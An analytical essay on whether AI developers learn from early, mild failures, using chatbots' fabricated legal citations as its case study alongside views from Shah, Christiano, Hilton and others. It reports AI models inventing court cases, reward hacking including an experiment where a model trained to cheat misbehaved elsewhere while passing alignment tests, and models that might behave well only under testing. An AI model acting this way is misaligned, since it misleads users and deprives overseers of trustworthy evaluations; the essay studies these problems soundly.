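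In August 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told AI Impacts in the interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that he expected AI systems to fail in limited ways before they failed catastrophically. He also expected researchers to learn from those failures instead of patching the surface problem and releasing the system again. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly.

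Shah said that historical case studies could change his mind about how AI researchers handle problems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from the same month, Christiano said he could learn from watching how institutions solve comparable problems. False citations are one such case. The argument holds only if the failure appears early and in a mild form, researchers study it, developers correct it before it spreads, and users find out about it in the meantime.

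### What went as the argument predicts

The weakness appeared early, in systems that could do little damage. A news summary with an invented party leader called Nigel Goldsmith is embarrassing, but anyone with the article can correct it. Researchers also studied the problem seriously, including how training and testing contribute to it and which signals inside models might help prevent it.

Error rates also fell overall. They rose after GPT-4o, but by late 2025 GPT-5.1 fabricated citations at about a quarter of GPT-3.5's rate.

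The case supports OpenAI's claim that real use exposes failures that theory misses. In the laboratory, neither TruthfulQA nor the early work on summaries could have revealed invented precedents, whereas Liu and colleagues could build their tests from real court filings.

However, the same fact weakens the case for relying on a long lead time. Researchers knew for years that models made false statements, but the fabricated citations that harmed litigants became visible only when large numbers of people asked a chatbot for sources. Even when a general warning comes years ahead, the specific one may come only weeks before the consequences.

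### Where correction fell behind

Knowledge of confabulation stayed mostly among people who followed AI closely. Years after OpenAI's launch notice, some lawyers and many litigants without lawyers still seemed unaware that chatbots invent cases. OpenAI's argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt depends on information reaching the people who are supposed to adapt.

Use of the models also spread quickly. Suppose the number of citations people take from a model doubles every d months, while the share that is false halves every h months. After t months,

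false citations = starting number × 2^(t/d − t/h)

The total number of false citations falls only if the time the error rate takes to halve, h, is shorter than the time use takes to double, d. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the fabricated share in ChatGPT's legal drafts fell from about 25% to 6.57%. That is almost two halvings in two years, so h was about 12 months on average. The number of false citations from ChatGPT's free default models would have fallen only if legal use took more than a year to double. Nobody has measured how fast legal use grew, but American database entries involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, and better detection is unlikely to account for all of the increase.

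A slower release might have allowed more time to correct errors. OpenAI released its earlier model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and now says it did so because it believed AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees and argues that the staged release was already iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can learn from deployment without giving everyone access at once. OpenAI could have offered ChatGPT to a few thousand people first, including some lawyers, and might have discovered the invented precedents that way.

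Reducing confabulation could also drive users away. A model can avoid most false citations by declining to cite, but a lawyer who asks for five cases and gets two may switch to another chatbot. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote TruthfulQA, recognised this problem before ChatGPT's release. His *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* set the goal of a model that is truthful and also competitive with the best models of its time. He thought this would take a lot of work but no fundamental new insight.

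Hilton's provisional target was that, in ordinary use, no more than one in 1,000 of the claims a model makes without hedging should be "negligent falsehoods", by which he meant statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known it. In the legal drafting test, GPT-5.1 fabricated about 66 of every 1,000 citations. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the test used difficult prompts and some of the fabrications may not have been negligent, but a gap that large suggests developers had not reached his target for legal citations by late 2025.

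Christiano (2022) had described a reason for slow progress in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. He agrees that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. But he expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality will not "force" them to solve it until it is too late. He was writing about AI systems that might take power from humans. On a much smaller scale, ChatGPT was also a success while it was still inventing court cases.

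Commercial pressure had some effect. Legal publishers advertised low hallucination rates because their customers wanted accurate research. But users bear the penalties for false citations, so developers have less reason to give up usefulness for accuracy than they would if they were penalized themselves.

Shah's expectation that researchers would correct the cause, not just the symptom, has also proved only partly correct. Models can still misdescribe retrieved documents, and several well-known tests still reward guessing.

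### Inability or misalignment

Confabulation could be a capability limit rather than an alignment failure, meaning that the model cannot do what the user asks. If so, we can learn less from this case about iterative alignment.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano defines intent alignment narrowly, as an AI system trying to do what its users want. He told AI Impacts that an AI system helping to build a nuclear reactor might fail because it understands too little about nuclear waste, and that this part of the problem belongs to people who work on nuclear waste. By the same reasoning, a model that tries to cite a real case but gets the page number wrong has made an error of ability. But nobody can tell from a false citation what, if anything, the model was trying to do.

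Under OpenAI's broader definition, behaviour is misaligned if it is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. A lawyer who asks for precedents wants real ones, so inventing a case meets that definition whatever went on inside the model.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) approach the question through honesty. In *Truthful AI*, they use "lies", in quotation marks, for falsehoods that are "actively selected for", and propose truthfulness standards for AI that become stricter over time. Under their definition, a false citation that training favoured could be a lie even if the model held no belief about it, but Naboulsi could not prove that training had favoured it.

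Evans's *Truthful and honest AI* separates truthful systems, which avoid stating falsehoods, from honest ones, which accurately report what they believe. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines lying as generating statements the model believes to be false. An invented citation is always untruthful in Evans's sense, but it is dishonest only if the model believes something else, and the evidence from inside the models does not settle whether it does.

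Also in 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They said that honesty includes expressing an appropriate degree of uncertainty. A model that guesses a page number without expressing any doubt fails that standard, even if it doesn't believe the number is wrong.

Hilton's idea of negligence fits the citation cases best because it separates the missing knowledge from the avoidable guess. He thinks falsehoods in general are more likely to come from a lack of ability, but he counts a negligent falsehood as a clear alignment failure, since the model should have been able to avoid it. A model that has not stored the page number of a case lacks the ability to supply it. If the model could have recognised that gap and still presents a guess as a reference, the falsehood is negligent.

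Naboulsi provides some evidence that inability does not fully explain fabrication. His post-trained models fabricated far more when asked for citations, although their knowledge had not changed. He points out that if inability were the whole explanation, fabrication should depend only on how hard a citation is to produce. Even if the models were just following the instruction, inventing a source to satisfy a request does not give users what they want.

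If confabulation were purely a lack of ability, each better model should need less correction, and we could learn little from the case about systems that could behave well but don't. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example in which the stronger model does worse. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weak model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because it has learned more about what people write, including their superstitions.

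Liu and colleagues dispute the common view that better models will eliminate legal hallucinations. In their data, GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. The data do not show why, though one possibility is a difference in how OpenAI trained the two models to handle uncertainty. This result makes it unwise to assume that more capable models will solve the problem, and it suggests that developers need to test for it with every release.

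Reward hacking has a similar history. Researchers documented it years before ChatGPT in simple systems, such as a program that steered a boat in circles to collect bonus points instead of finishing a race. Those early failures were harmless and easy to see, but later ones can be harmful and hard to see. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. The model then behaved badly in situations very different from those tasks, yet it appeared as well aligned as before on many standard alignment tests. Early documentation gave researchers a name for the problem and many examples, but did not stop it from returning in stronger models.

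### Why worse failures may be harder to catch

False citations are unusually easy to check. Anyone with a good legal database can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, and Avianca's lawyers reported the missing cases two weeks after the brief. People would have no such test for a wrong answer to a question that no human can solve. Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he worries about overseeing models whose arguments people struggle to follow. Current systems mostly do not pose that difficulty, so he regards success in aligning them as weak evidence about later ones.

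False citations were easy to detect, but this did not lead to quick correction. Bumpers, a 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, rests on the hypothesis that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. A database search has always been enough to reveal an invented case, but the harm continued because many users did not run the search and models kept inventing cases.

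Confabulation is also not strategic, as far as anyone has shown. Naboulsi explicitly does not claim that the models he tested were deceiving anyone on purpose. This matters for testing, because a system that recognised tests and behaved well only during them could pass with any number of prompts. If a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, and writes 3,000 citations in a representative test with none false, its true error rate is very probably below one in 1,000. A model with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of producing no false citations in the test.

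Shah accepts that a misaligned system might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point. He still expects developers to see many of the underlying problems early enough to work on them. A commenter in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers passing that point the central difficulty, because people can observe earlier failures and learn from them, but afterward "failure kills the observer". Gradual progress does not remove that boundary. False citations fall well short of it, because people lose money, time and sometimes a lawsuit, but everyone involved can learn from the mistake.

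Trying to correct a problem can also hide it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes developers who notice a failure and try to train it away, but only make it harder to see. If developers rewarded a model only for citing cases that exist, it might learn to attach unsupported claims to real cases, which a simple lookup would not catch. Most of the bad citations in the Colombian benchmark were of this kind, though that does not show that training caused them.

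### Why the case may look worse than it is

Courts did not need new law to respond to Mata, because Rule 11 already applied. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably stress this, since they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that existing institutions can manage much of AI's risk, as they did with earlier technologies. The invented cases did not save Mata's lawsuit, and judges, law librarians and researchers have since created rules, training courses, databases and checking programs to deal with fabricated citations.

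Slow correction may also have been a reasonable choice. In 2019, Shah argued that developers were right to keep releasing AI systems that were not fair, because the benefits outweighed the harm while researchers worked on the problem. The same may be true of chatbots that sometimes invent cases. If so, the citation record shows how developers and courts treat a moderate harm, and they might respond much faster to a dangerous one. Shah expected AI developers to be careful about extinction because it would be as bad for them as for everyone else, but false citations mostly harmed people other than the developers.

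Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread as fast as people and organisations change how they work. That fits law firms that spend months choosing a research tool better than it fits Schwartz, who could open ChatGPT without any decision by his firm. When individuals can adopt a technology on their own, its failures can affect an institution before the institution has made any decision about it.

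Courts responded at very different speeds. Judge Starr in Texas was requiring certifications by the end of May 2023, within weeks of the first reports about Mata. The Florida Supreme Court's verification rule came about 35 months after the Mata sanctions, roughly as long as the sanctions had taken to follow the warning about GPT-3. In his summary of the 2026 interview with Shah, Wiblin reports that Shah expects safety research largely to keep pace if AI progress becomes very fast, but does not expect governance to do so. If a more dangerous failure caused serious harm three months after a system's release, as false citations did with ChatGPT, a rule that took 35 months to write would come far too late.
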